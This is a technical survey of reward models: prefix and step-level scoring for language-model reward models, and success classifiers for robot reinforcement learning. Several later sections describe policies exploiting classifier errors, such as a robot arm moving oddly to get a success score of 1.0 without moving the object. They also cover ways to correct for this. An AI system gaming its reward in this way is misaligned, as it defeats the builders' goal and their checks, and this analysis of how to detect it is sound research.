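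Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, scored answers to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

A reward model's scores for prefixes can correlate perfectly with the expected final scores and still be wrong. Suppose three prefixes have expected final scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the reward model scores them 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4. The correlation is perfect, and a search that keeps the best prefix would choose correctly. But a program that discards prefixes below 5 would discard none of them, and a step that raises the expected score by 2 would get credit for only 0.2.

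Pooling different prompts can also inflate the correlation between prefix scores and final scores. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the average score for each prompt, so all answers to one prompt may score around 2 and all answers to another around 8, from the first tokens to the last. The two prompts together would then show a strong correlation even if the prefix scores couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones within either prompt. Guided search only compares answers to the same prompt, so this correlation wouldn't show whether prefix scores are useful for it.

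Another problem is that the prefix can be most or all of the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their answers have fewer than 100 tokens, so the "partial" answer is the whole answer and gets the same score. If 40% of the answers were that short, and short and long answers had the same average and spread of scores, a correlation of 0.68 among the longer answers would give 0.81 overall (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.68). Quamar and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, so three blocks always covered at least three-quarters of the text. Part of the rise to 0.97 therefore comes from this overlap.

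The early correlations are more informative, and they fit the results of Xie and colleagues. A Kendall's τ of 0.42 means that the prefix scores rank about 71% of pairs in the same order as the final scores. If the final scores agree with human preferences 72% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the prefix scores should agree with human preferences in 0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28, or about 59% of pairs, which is within the 57–60% range that Xie and colleagues measured.

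Scores with errors of this size can still be useful. Quamar and colleagues used them to choose among candidate blocks, sampling more candidates early in the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, the resulting answers beat the model's ordinary answers in 78% of comparisons, compared with 69% for choosing the best of 30 complete answers with the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues found that starting an answer with fewer than ten tokens from a stronger model significantly raised its final score. This shows that the opening affects the result, but not that a reward model can recognise a good opening.

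To test prefix scores directly, a developer can have the intended language model complete a prefix 20 times and compare the prefix's score with the average score of the 20 complete answers. The comparison should use several prefixes for each prompt, all of the same length, and exclude answers that end before that length.

### Training on prefixes

The simplest fix is to train the reward model on unfinished answers. Xie and colleagues cut both answers in a pair at the same randomly chosen length and keep the original preference as the label. The model then learns which prefix is more likely to belong to the better answer, much as a robot classifier learns the probability of the outcome when every earlier state gets the final state's label.

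Many such labels are misleading because the better answer may start badly. Xie and colleagues therefore use a second reward model as a filter. It removes pairs of prefixes that it ranks in the opposite order to their labels, and gives more weight to pairs where its two scores are far apart. Without the filter, guided search produced repetitive text, such as a recipe for scrambled eggs that ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

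With the filter, agreement rose to about 65% after 50 tokens. The gain is small, but agreement was only 72% for complete pairs, so there was probably little room for more. The new reward model also undid most of the harm on GSM8K. With guidance at every token, the smaller language model solved 52.5% of the problems instead of 45.5%, and the larger one 61.0% instead of 55.0%. Both still did slightly worse than without guidance.

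### Making successive scores agree

Nikulkov's repair keeps the complete answers and adds two terms to the loss. Writing r_k for the output at token k and r_K for the output at the last token, they are:

L_lookahead = Σ ( r_k − r_K )²

L_smooth = Σ ( r_{k−1} − r_k )²

Training treats the later score in each bracket as a fixed target and moves the earlier score towards it. The lookahead term leads to the expected final score because the average minimises the expected squared error. If a prefix leads to final scores of 9, 7, 1 and 0 with the probabilities in the first column of the pens example, the best prediction is 6.1. The smoothness term passes information back one token at a time. The robot reward model eVTA₀ is trained similarly, by moving each estimate towards a later one.

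For the version based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%. The weights have to be small. With the lookahead term alone, accuracy on complete answers was 92.7% at a weight of 0.01 but fell to 72.8% at a weight of 1.

Nikulkov then tested whether the repaired model's outputs were expected final scores, starting with a test for bias. Early in an answer, the model scored the eventually preferred answers too low and the rejected ones too high. Even exact expected values would show this pattern, because the answers are grouped by how they turned out, so it isn't evidence of a fault. In the pens example, the prefix is worth 6.1, but the continuations that reach the right total score 8.4 on average, so the correct value looks too low when only those continuations are considered.

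In the second test, the error shrank as the prefix grew, as expected. It was still above zero just before the end, because the score often jumps when the answer stops. Until then, the language model could still add something right or wrong.

The third test did find a fault. If each prefix score were exactly the expected final score, the change from prefix score to final score would be uncorrelated with the prefix score. Instead, answers whose prefixes scored high tended to finish higher still, so the prefix scores were too close together. Nikulkov also calculated this correlation separately for preferred and rejected answers, but that grouping would normally lower the correlation, since a preferred answer with a low-scoring start has further to rise. The prefix scores therefore only approximate the expected final scores.

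Prefix scores are also expectations of the model's own final score, not of the true quality. If the reward model overrates long answers, its prefix scores will favour openings that lead to long answers. The repair doesn't make the model more general. On half-finished answers, a version trained on one set of preferences was 84.6% accurate on new pairs from the same set, but only 58.0% on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on complete answers fell slightly more, from 92.1% to 62.6%.

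### Giving text a goal state

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) applies a method from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The reward model represents the text up to each token as a list of numbers. In addition to using the usual loss, training makes the representation at one point in a preferred answer similar to the representation at a later point in the same answer, and dissimilar to one from the rejected answer. The "goal" is the average representation of the preferred answers' final tokens, and a partial answer's score is the similarity of its representation to that goal, from −1 to 1.

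Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions to each competition problem in the MATH dataset and discarded every solution whose score fell below zero. They then chose the most common answer among the rest. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%, and stopping each discarded solution at its first negative score would have saved 55.6% of the tokens.

The filter is imprecise. It discarded 65.6% of the solutions, while the share of correct ones rose from 40.2% to 52.0%. If these averages can be combined, it removed about 72% of the wrong solutions and 55% of the right ones. Voting can still work after this loss because the right solutions only have to outnumber those that give any one wrong answer. If a system wrote only one solution per problem, the filter would discard more than half of its correct solutions.

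Similarity to the goal also doesn't mean the goal has been reached. Nath and colleagues note that an unfinished text can score highly if it is likely to end well, which is a drawback when the reward should depend on completion.

### Learning which step was wrong

For maths and programming, builders often want a score that shows whether there has been an error so far, so that they can find the first wrong step. People can label each step, but this takes much more work than checking only the final answer. The common shortcut is to sample several completions from each step and label the step by whether they reach the right answer. This measures the chance of success from that step, so a wrong step that is easily corrected can get a good label, and a correct step in a hard problem can get a bad one.

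In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model directly for "no error so far" by having it estimate the probability p_t that each prefix contains an error. They assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one prefix contains an error, so the obvious way to combine the probabilities is to take the largest and compare it with the label for the final answer.

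In one experiment, a reward model trained only on labels for complete solutions gave meaningful scores only to the complete solution and a constant score to every earlier prefix. The complete solution contains all the earlier prefixes, so the model can predict the label from it alone, and flagging an error earlier does not reduce the loss. The same ambiguity affects any model trained only on endings.

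Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average in which prefixes with a higher p_t count more:

p̂ = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

A small α makes this close to the maximum, and a large α makes it close to a plain average. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3:

| Scores for the five prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last flagged) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
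| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (all flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label is 1, so the maximum can't distinguish the three rows. With α = 1, flagging the error before the end lowers the loss substantially, but flagging the two correct prefixes as well lowers it even more. Only right solutions that contain similar prefixes counteract this. Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, the true labels are the only minimum of the loss, provided that correct prefixes don't occur almost exclusively in wrong solutions. The proof therefore depends on coverage, as in the robot case.

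ProcessBench is a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at locating the first error in wrong solutions and its accuracy at recognising solutions without errors. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 40.2, compared with 27.8 for labelling steps by sampled completions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8.

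Nikulkov's method treats a large enough drop in the expected score as an error. It scored 44.9 on the same benchmark after training on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers, though with a different language model and different data. After training on general preferences instead, it scored only 23.7. The best model in Nikulkov's comparison, which learned from labels for individual steps, scored 78.3.

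Part of this gap may come from the outcome labels, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To avoid this problem, Jia and colleagues used human step labels to mark whether each solution contained an error, but hid where the error was. With α = 0.2, their method performed almost as well as a model trained on the full step labels.

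## Collecting labels that cover intermediate states

A classifier meant to detect whether the goal is currently met needs labels for states in the middle of episodes. Developers can get these labels before policy training in several ways, from reusing old recordings to having a person judge every frame. The methods that need less human labeling fill in missing labels by assuming something about when success happens or how common it is, and they fail when that assumption is wrong.

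### Recordings without new labels

A pretrained model may need no labels. *TOPReward* (2026) scores robot videos using the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its possible answers. On 279 recorded attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's trained success output. This test compares whole attempts, so it doesn't measure accuracy at earlier steps.

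Builders can also make training examples artificially. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, created examples of success by editing images of the starting scene into 1,024 goal images per task. More often, the builder has successful demonstrations but lacks examples of failure.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) simulates failures by playing part of a demonstration backward. Its model takes the video so far and predicts progress, defined as t/T at step t of a T-step demonstration. A rewound video plays forward to a random step i and then backward for k frames. With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the targets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3. If the gripper closes on a cup at step i, the video looks a little like a robot grasping the cup and then dropping it.

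Rewinding helped on 17 simulated tasks that were new to the model. Zhang and colleagues ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by each model's average reward. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. An average over a whole attempt doesn't show whether the reward falls at the moment something goes wrong.

A rewound frame keeps the progress value it had in the original video, so a model that judges single frames learns nothing new from it. Rewinding helps a model that takes a history of frames, because the number of frames so far no longer determines the progress value. But it doesn't add any states that successful robots avoid. Cutting successful videos short, as *RoboReward* does, doesn't add them either.

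Real setbacks also look different from rewound video. In a reversed grasp, the gripper lowers the cup to its exact starting position and then opens. A cup that slips out falls within a few frames and may land on its side, while the gripper stays in the air. Liang and colleagues make the same point about dropped objects. Rewinding is more realistic for setbacks such as a drawer sliding shut. Zhang and colleagues argue that physically impossible sequences shouldn't matter because the robot will never produce them. That may be true, but the model still has no examples of the setbacks the robot will produce.

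### One label per episode

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) compared labels for episodes with labels for steps in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*. They used a simulated robot arm with four tasks: insertion, sliding, stacking a banana and putting an object in a box. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for training the reward classifier. The classifier then scored recorded steps, and an offline algorithm used those scores to train a policy from the recordings, without controlling the robot.

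For the episode-level methods, the classifier received 181, 199, 206 and 371 successful episodes on the four tasks as demonstrations (D_E). The other episodes (D_U) had no labels and included both successes and failures.

The simplest method uses flat labels, which are 1 at every step of a demonstration and 0 at every step of an unlabelled episode. With one classifier p(s) per task, the loss is:

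L_flat = E_{D_E}[ −log p(s_t) ] + E_{D_U}[ −log(1 − p(s_t)) ]

Many of these labels are wrong. Steps in a demonstration get the label 1 even before the robot has touched anything. Only about one in 16 successful episodes became a demonstration, so the rest get the label 0 even at steps where the task was complete.

Time-guided labels reduce the errors in the demonstrations. They are 0 up to a switch time t_0 and 1 afterward, and the unlabelled episodes keep their zeros:

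L_time = E_{D_E, t ≤ t_0}[ −log(1 − p(s_t)) ] + E_{D_E, t > t_0}[ −log p(s_t) ] + E_{D_U}[ −log(1 − p(s_t)) ]

All demonstrations of a task share one t_0, so the method assumes they succeed at about the same time. If t_0 is too early, the robot's approach is labeled as success. If t_0 falls after a fast demonstration ends, that demonstration contributes no positive labels.

Someone with similar data could avoid this problem by working out the switch time separately for each episode. Episodes in this experiment stopped 20 steps after success, or at step 400 if that came sooner, so the right switch time for a successful episode that ended before step 400 is exactly 20 steps before its end.

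Konyushkova and colleagues instead refined the labels with a second procedure. They split the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes into halves A and B and trained one time-guided classifier on each half. Each classifier then scored the half it had not trained on. A new classifier for half A learned from the scores q that the old classifier B had given:

L_refine = E_A[ −q log p(s_t) − (1 − q) log(1 − p(s_t)) ]

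The researchers trained the new classifier for half B on A's scores in the same way and repeated the exchange several times. Splitting the data matters because a network can memorise a wrong label and then return it unchanged.

Copying the demonstrators' actions without any reward scored only one-third to two-thirds as high as the same offline algorithm with the true reward. Using flat labels directly as rewards did even worse on insertion and sliding. A regularised classifier trained on flat labels did much better. The refined time-guided classifier was among the best methods on all four tasks and sometimes came close to the true reward.

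### A refinement round by hand

Suppose a cup demonstration in half B has eight steps and t_0 = 4. The robot is slow, so it still holds the cup above the shelf at steps 5 and 6 and sets it down only at step 7. The time-guided labels at steps 5 and 6 are therefore wrong.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the classifier for half A can recognise only four kinds of state. The three averages in L_time have equal weight, so its score for each kind of state is the first percentage in the row divided by the sum of all three:

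| State (invented numbers) | Demonstration frames after t_0 | Demonstration frames up to t_0 | Unlabelled frames | Score from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 0% | 70% | 35% | 0 |
| Cup lifted | 0% | 20% | 25% | 0 |
| Cup above shelf | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Cup on shelf | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |

For the cup above the shelf, the score is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.40. Most demonstrations in half A are faster than this one, so their late frames mostly show the cup on the shelf. Classifier A now relabels the slow demonstration:

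| | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Cup on table | Cup lifted | Cup above shelf | Cup on shelf |
| Goal holds now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time-guided label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label after one round | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the switch moves to the right place. The round also helps with the unlabelled episodes, because a frame in half B that shows the cup on the shelf now has a label of 0.80 instead of 0. Labels now depend on what a frame shows rather than on when it occurred and which set it came from.

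Refinement can't correct a switch time that is too early for every demonstration. If every demonstration were like the slow one, half of the frames after t_0 would show the cup above the shelf and half would show it on the shelf. Both states would score 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20), or 0.71, so refinement couldn't use the scores to tell them apart.

More rounds wouldn't change the result in this simple case, since the new classifier for half B would learn exactly the scores 0.40 and 0.80. Neural networks can improve further because they generalise between similar images. In the experiments, though, later rounds made little difference to the best policies and mainly improved the results of classifiers with poor initial settings.

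### Unlabelled successes

Treating unlabelled data as negative does little harm when success is rare, but the harm grows as the recorded robot succeeds more often. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) calls this a systematic bias that penalises real successes. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this bias using an estimate of how many successes the unlabelled data contains.

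Let η be the share of unlabelled states in which the goal holds. The unlabelled data is then a mixture of η successes and 1 − η failures. Its average loss under the label 0 is the sum of the losses on those two parts. Known successes provide an estimate of the first part, and subtracting it leaves the loss on failures. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use this correction, which in the notation of the cup example is:

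L_PU = η E_P[ −log p(s) ] + max( 0, E_U[ −log(1 − p(s)) ] − η E_P[ −log(1 − p(s)) ] )

P is the set of known successes and U is the unlabelled set. The loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can overfit and push the subtraction that estimates it below zero, so the formula limits the estimate to a minimum of zero. In practice, Xu and Denil allow the estimate to fall slightly below zero.

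Suppose the cup is on the shelf in 10% of unlabelled frames and in all the known successes. With η = 0.10, the subtraction cancels the penalty for scoring those unlabelled frames as successes. Frames with the cup above the shelf don't occur among the known successes, so their penalty remains. If the builder sets η to 0.05, the subtraction cancels only half the penalty on frames with the cup on the shelf, and those frames score 0.5. If η is too high, the second term can reach zero while the classifier still scores some failures as successes, and the loss then no longer penalizes those errors.

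Xu and Denil found this pattern on a simulated lifting task. The classifier tended to reject everything when η was low and accept everything when it was high. Of the values they tried, 0.5 worked best. They kept η fixed during policy training, although they point out that the true share should rise as the policy improves.

Another correction keeps the ordinary loss but lowers the cut-off. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) uses it to learn which states are permissible. If f is the share of all positive examples that have labels, the cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.5f. Suppose 100 frames show the cup on the shelf, but only 40 have labels. A classifier that counts each frame once scores this state 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all 100 successes, while the corrected cut-off of 0.20 accepts them.

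The correction assumes that the labelled successes are a random sample of all successes. Demonstrations often aren't, because people complete the task more neatly than a half-trained robot does. The correction also assumes that the positive labels are right. If an early switch time caused a quarter of the "cup above shelf" frames to be labelled as successes, that state would score 0.25, and the corrected cut-off would accept it even though the usual one would reject it. Builders should therefore fix wrong positive labels before correcting for missing ones.

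Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, tested the correction with flat labels on the same four tasks. The policy's average return rose from 173 to 214 on sliding and from 232 to 257 on stacking a banana, compared with 312 and 300 with the true reward. The correction could not remove the false labels on early frames because the positive set still included every frame of the demonstrations.

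Żołna and colleagues also tried preventing the classifier from telling demonstrations and unlabelled episodes apart by their first ten frames, in which the robot has hardly done anything. This raised the return to 224 on sliding but lowered it to 178 on stacking a banana.

Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabelled learning to estimate where a reward model is reliable. The states with reward labels are the positive examples, and the robot's own experience is the unlabelled set. A second classifier learns to recognise states like the labelled ones, and the robot gets no reward in other states. In the lifting task, an ordinary reward model kept giving high rewards after the robot dropped the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. The second classifier removed the reward once the gripper left the view. This prevents some false rewards without new labels, but a real success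 in an unfamiliar state would also get no reward.

### Labels for every step

For their step-level methods, Konyushkova and colleagues used 28, 16, 19 and 47 successful episodes on the four tasks, with the true label r_t at every step. The loss on these episodes is ordinary cross-entropy:

L_step = E_{D_E}[ −r_t log p(s_t) − (1 − r_t) log(1 − p(s_t)) ]

Training on these episodes alone gave uneven results, sometimes worse than copying the demonstrators' actions. The researchers then added the unlabelled episodes with the label 0:

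L_step+flat = L_step + E_{D_U}[ −log(1 − p(s_t)) ]

This version performed almost as well as the true reward on all four tasks. Up to eight times as many labelled episodes made little difference to its performance, so it needed few step labels. The version without unlabelled data improved substantially with more labels but seldom caught up.

Adding the unlabelled set helped despite its many false zeros (it contained more than 99% of the successful episodes), partly because the loss averages the two sets separately. If a success state makes up 10% of the labelled frames and 5% of the unlabelled ones, the score that minimises the loss is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 0.67. A state that is never a success scores 0, however common it is. The false zeros therefore lower the scores of successes but leave them above those of failures. The unlabelled data also adds many failures that successful episodes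 don't contain.

Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that step labels aren't needed when 200–300 demonstrations are available, but can compensate when there are only 20–50. The episode-level methods used between 6 and 13 times as many successful episodes to reach similar results. Step labels are therefore most useful when successes are scarce or expensive to record. They may also take less work than they seem to, because if success lasts until the end of the episode, an annotator only has to mark when it begins.

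The comparison understates the labelling effort behind the episode-label method. To choose t_0 and other settings, the researchers also labelled every step of 89, 101, 76 and 59 episodes on the four tasks, more than they used to train the step-level classifiers in the main experiments. Refinement made the choice of settings less important, but checking the result still requires some step labels.

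The conclusion also depends on how the policy learns. The algorithm in the main experiments mostly imitates recorded actions and uses the reward to choose among them, which makes it tolerant of errors in the reward. Another offline algorithm, D4PG, failed to learn a useful policy from one of the learned rewards, although it had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward.

Later work has mostly labeled more informative events. The survey by Liang and colleagues lists data sets in which people marked stages, retries or whether each transition gained or lost progress, as well as one with about 5,000 real failures and their causes. These labels cover setbacks, which successful demonstrations rarely contain. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* avoids step labels by passing the final outcome back through the episode. It learns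 the probability of eventual success, so it doesn't replace labels for whether the goal holds now.

### Labelling while a person controls the robot

In *PAKT*, a person labels frames while recording them. Before policy training, the person controls the robot through short attempts at the task and holds down a button while the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down are positive, and all others are negative. Each task has about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. If frames were recorded at ten per second, the rate at which the policy acts, this would take only about seven and a half minutes, not counting resets.

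The procedure follows that of Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They train a separate success classifier for each task and give a reward only on completion. The *PAKT* recordings deliberately include hard negatives, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. These provide examples near the goal, which training on final states often lacks, and a person can create them without waiting for the robot to fail in these ways.

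After training with this reward, the policies succeeded in 98–100% of their final trials. *PAKT* attributes much of the reward's reliability to the hard negatives, but doesn't compare it with a classifier trained without them, so the size of their contribution is unknown. The person also has to think of the failures in advance, though the policy can supply others later, as it learns.

Button labels are least accurate near the moment of success. At ten frames per second, a person who reacts 0.3 seconds late mislabels three frames at each press, and these are among the hardest frames to classify. A builder can leave out a few frames on either side of each press and release, then label some of them by hand. The 1,500 positives could come from just 50 successes of three seconds each. Varying the object's position, the lighting and the arm's pose adds more information than holding the button longer.

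When there are many goals, the labels should record which slot the module is in. A state with the module in the second of four slots is then a positive example for that slot and a hard negative for the other three.

### Spending two hours of labelling time

Suppose a builder has 4,000 recorded attempts by the cup robot, 72% of them successful, and one person has two hours for labelling. Checking an outcome takes 6 seconds, marking when success begins and ends takes another 30 seconds, and judging a single frame takes 3 seconds. In the main experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues, the largest data sets had 371 successes with episode labels or 47 with step labels. Finding 371 successes would take about 52 minutes, while finding and marking 47 would take about 30 minutes, so step labels are the better choice here. If the builder already had 371 human demonstrations, the episode labels would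 take no time and the person could spend the two hours on failures.

One reasonable plan is:

| Work | Amount | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from different attempts, for testing | 400 | 20 |
| Successful attempts, with the start and end of success marked | 47 | 30 |
| Staged hard examples, labelled with a button | 80 | 40 |
| Frames chosen after training a first classifier | 600 | 30 |

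The random frames come first because without them the builder can't tell whether the other labels worked. They can also be used to estimate η for the positive-unlabelled correction. If 68 of the 400 frames show the cup on the shelf, η is about 0.17. The 47 successes should be a random sample too, which makes the correction's main assumption more plausible than with human demonstrations.

The staged examples should separate success from what usually accompanies it. Some should be failures, with the cup held just above the shelf, or left on the wrong shelf or the floor with the arm at rest. Others should be successes with the arm still above the cup. Each example takes 30 seconds to set up and record.

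For the last 600 frames, the builder could use a method like SURE, which Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. SURE favours states where the reward model is uncertain and from which the current policy can reach states that seem valuable. On four simulated tasks, SURE needed labels for 0.15–3.17% of the states to train policies that reached 95% of the return possible with full reward labels. On three of those tasks, SURE needed 0.20%, 0.15% and 0.71%, while random selection needed 2.25%, 2.88% and 7.06%. The labels were exact rewards from the simulator, so a person's mistakes would reduce the benefit.

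SURE measures uncertainty by how well the labelled examples cover a state's features, so it can miss a wrong rule, such as "arm withdrawn", that gives confident scores on familiar-looking frames. The builder could use 300 of the 600 labels on uncertain frames and the other 300 on frames that the first classifier scores as successes, which include all of its false positives. If the classifier has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and the cup is on the shelf in 17% of frames, about 61 of those 300 frames would be false positives, compared with about 12 in a random set of 300.

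## Using the score while the policy learns

Labels collected before training describe states that earlier policies reached. A policy trained on the classifier's score moves towards the states that score highest, and some of those scores are wrong. Developers can keep correcting the classifier during training, or use the score in a way that limits how much reward the policy can get from an error.

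### Why a policy finds errors that a random test misses

Suppose the robot can hold the cup in front of the shelf at an odd angle that the classifier scores as a success. This pose makes up 0.1% of the states that the untrained policy visits. A builder who labels 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing it. Over 100,000 states, the policy reaches the pose about 100 times and gets a reward each time, so the learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. If each round of training doubles the odds of the pose, it makes up about 50% of visited states after ten rounds.

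Rewards for real successes have the same effect, but an unskilled robot rarely gets any. If the cup is on the shelf in 0.01% of early states, ten of every eleven rewards are for the odd pose.

Robohub's *End to End Deep Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier return a success probability of 1.0, although the object wasn't on the marker. The classifier had never been trained on failures of that kind.

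Test results go out of date as the policy learns, because the distribution of visited states, d_all, depends on the policy. In the cup example, the error rate on visited states rises by about 50 percentage points even though the classifier doesn't change. A builder needs to draw a new random sample after each round of training and score it separately from the old one.

### Adding visited states as negatives

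*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which corrects the classifier while the policy learns. The user supplies only examples of success. As *SERL* describes it, the program adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set with the label 0, and updates the classifier after each round.

Some of these labels are wrong, because a good policy does reach the goal. To see why the method can still work, let p_G(s) be the share of success examples that show state s, and d_π(s) the share of visited states that do. If training draws equally from the two sets, state s contributes this much to the loss, apart from a constant factor:

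−p_G(s) log D(s) − d_π(s) log(1 − D(s))

D(s) is the classifier's score. The derivative with respect to D(s) is −p_G(s)/D(s) + d_π(s)/(1 − D(s)), and setting it to zero gives the best score:

D*(s) = p_G(s) / ( p_G(s) + d_π(s) )

Here is the result for the cup robot, if every success example shows the cup on the shelf:

| State (invented numbers) | Success examples | Visited, early | Best score, early | Visited, late | Best score, late |
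|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd pose in front of shelf | 0% | 50% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Cup on shelf | 100% | 1% | 0.99 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Everything else | 0% | 49% | 0 | 8% | 0 |

The odd pose never appears among the success examples, so the optimal score for it becomes 0 as soon as the policy visits it. In practice, a network needs many examples of the pose before its output changes, but a policy that exploits the pose produces those examples by visiting it repeatedly.

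The score for the real goal falls towards one half as the policy improves. A score of 0.53 means that a picture of the cup on the shelf is about equally likely to come from either set, not that the cup is only 53% likely to be on the shelf. If the reward is log D, the shelf still gives a much higher reward per step (−0.63) than an odd pose with a score of 0.01 (−4.6). If the policy drifts away from the shelf, d_π falls there and the score rises again. However, a fixed threshold of 0.85, as in *PAKT*, would reject every success while the score is near one half.

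The score also depends on which successes the policy reaches most often. If the cup is at the left end of the shelf in 10% of the examples but 50% of visited states, the best score for that position is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17. The right end, with 10% of the examples and 1% of visited states, scores 0.91, although a cup at either end meets the goal equally well.

The original VICE doesn't use log D as the reward. It builds the policy's probability of taking action a in state s into the classifier:

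D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The network learns the reward, f. An output of one half means only that exp f equals π(a | s), so it doesn't force the reward to a fixed value. According to Singh and colleagues, f converges to the log-probability of success.

VICE also covers many of the intermediate states that endpoint training leaves out, because it takes negatives from every step of an episode. A cup held above the shelf at step 30 gets the label 0, which is the correct "holds now" value. The positives are still limited to the user's examples. If these all show the arm back at rest, VICE will train the classifier to treat a cup that the robot has just released as a failure. Adding negatives also can't help when a success and a failure produce the same camera image.

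Singh and colleagues report that the original method usually needed about 50,000 success examples for tasks with images, as well as millions of steps of experience. They changed it to draw negative examples from stored experience and used 80 success images per task on a real robot. *SERL* offers VICE as an alternative to an ordinary classifier, while *PAKT* trains its classifier in advance.

Newer systems also train predictive models on the policy's own failures. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a video model to generate imagined robot attempts. To test the model, the researchers gave it the starting images and actions from 50 recorded clips of the robot handling objects. After training on expert demonstrations, the model showed success for 11 of the 20 attempts that had really failed. After further training on the policy's real attempts, it did so for only one, but it missed four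 of the 30 real successes, up from two. Training on real outcomes avoids VICE's false labels, but requires someone to record whether each attempt worked.

### When a visited state really is a success

The share of wrong negative labels grows as the policy improves. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in AGILE, a method for training agents to follow many instructions. AGILE's reward model scores pairs of an instruction and a state. The positives are stored states that satisfy an instruction, and the negatives are states from any step of an episode, paired with the instruction the agent was following. The policy gets a reward of 1 at every step where the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so if a goal state's score falls from 0.53 to 0.49, its reward drops from 1 to 0.

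AGILE therefore ranks the visited states by score and uses only the lowest-scoring share, ρ, as negatives, because the highest-scoring states are the most likely to be real successes. The best value of ρ was 25%, which meant discarding three-quarters of the visited states.

This is less extreme than it sounds, because episodes lasted 30 steps on a five-by-five grid. An agent that meets its goal after eight steps and then leaves everything in place spends the other 22 steps, or 73% of the episode, in successful states.

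The first set of tasks had 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for an agent trained with the true reward and an extra reward-prediction task. With larger values of ρ, AGILE learned faster at first but got worse after 100–200 million steps, as real successes accumulated among the negatives.

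The reward model also remained useful when the environment changed. Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares impossible to move, which lowered success on instructions involving them from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the old reward model frozen raised success to 69.3%.

Discarding the highest-scoring states has a serious drawback, because exploited states also score high. If the odd pose has the highest scores and makes up 60% of visited states, AGILE with ρ = 25% discards every instance of it and never labels the pose as a failure. If the pose makes up 90% of visited states, a sixth of its instances remain as negatives. The ranking also pools all instructions, so the states from an exploit that works for only one instruction could all be discarded.

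The positive-unlabelled correction avoids discarding states, but the share of successes, η, changes during training, and so does the right value of ρ. A builder can estimate both from the random sample collected after each round. If 20% of the sample are successes, AGILE should discard roughly the top 20%, and it can discard more as the policy improves. A person also needs to check some of the discarded states, because the ranking can't distinguish successes from confident errors.

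### Asking a person about the highest scores

In Singh and colleagues' method, a program chooses which states a person should check. At fixed intervals, it selects the state with the highest success score since the last query and asks the person whether that state is a success. It then adds the answer to the training data and updates the classifier.

Asking about the states where the classifier was most uncertain didn't work very well. An exploited pose can have a score of 0.99, so a search for scores near 0.5 would miss it. False positives have high scores by definition, and the policy is already being trained to reach high-scoring states.

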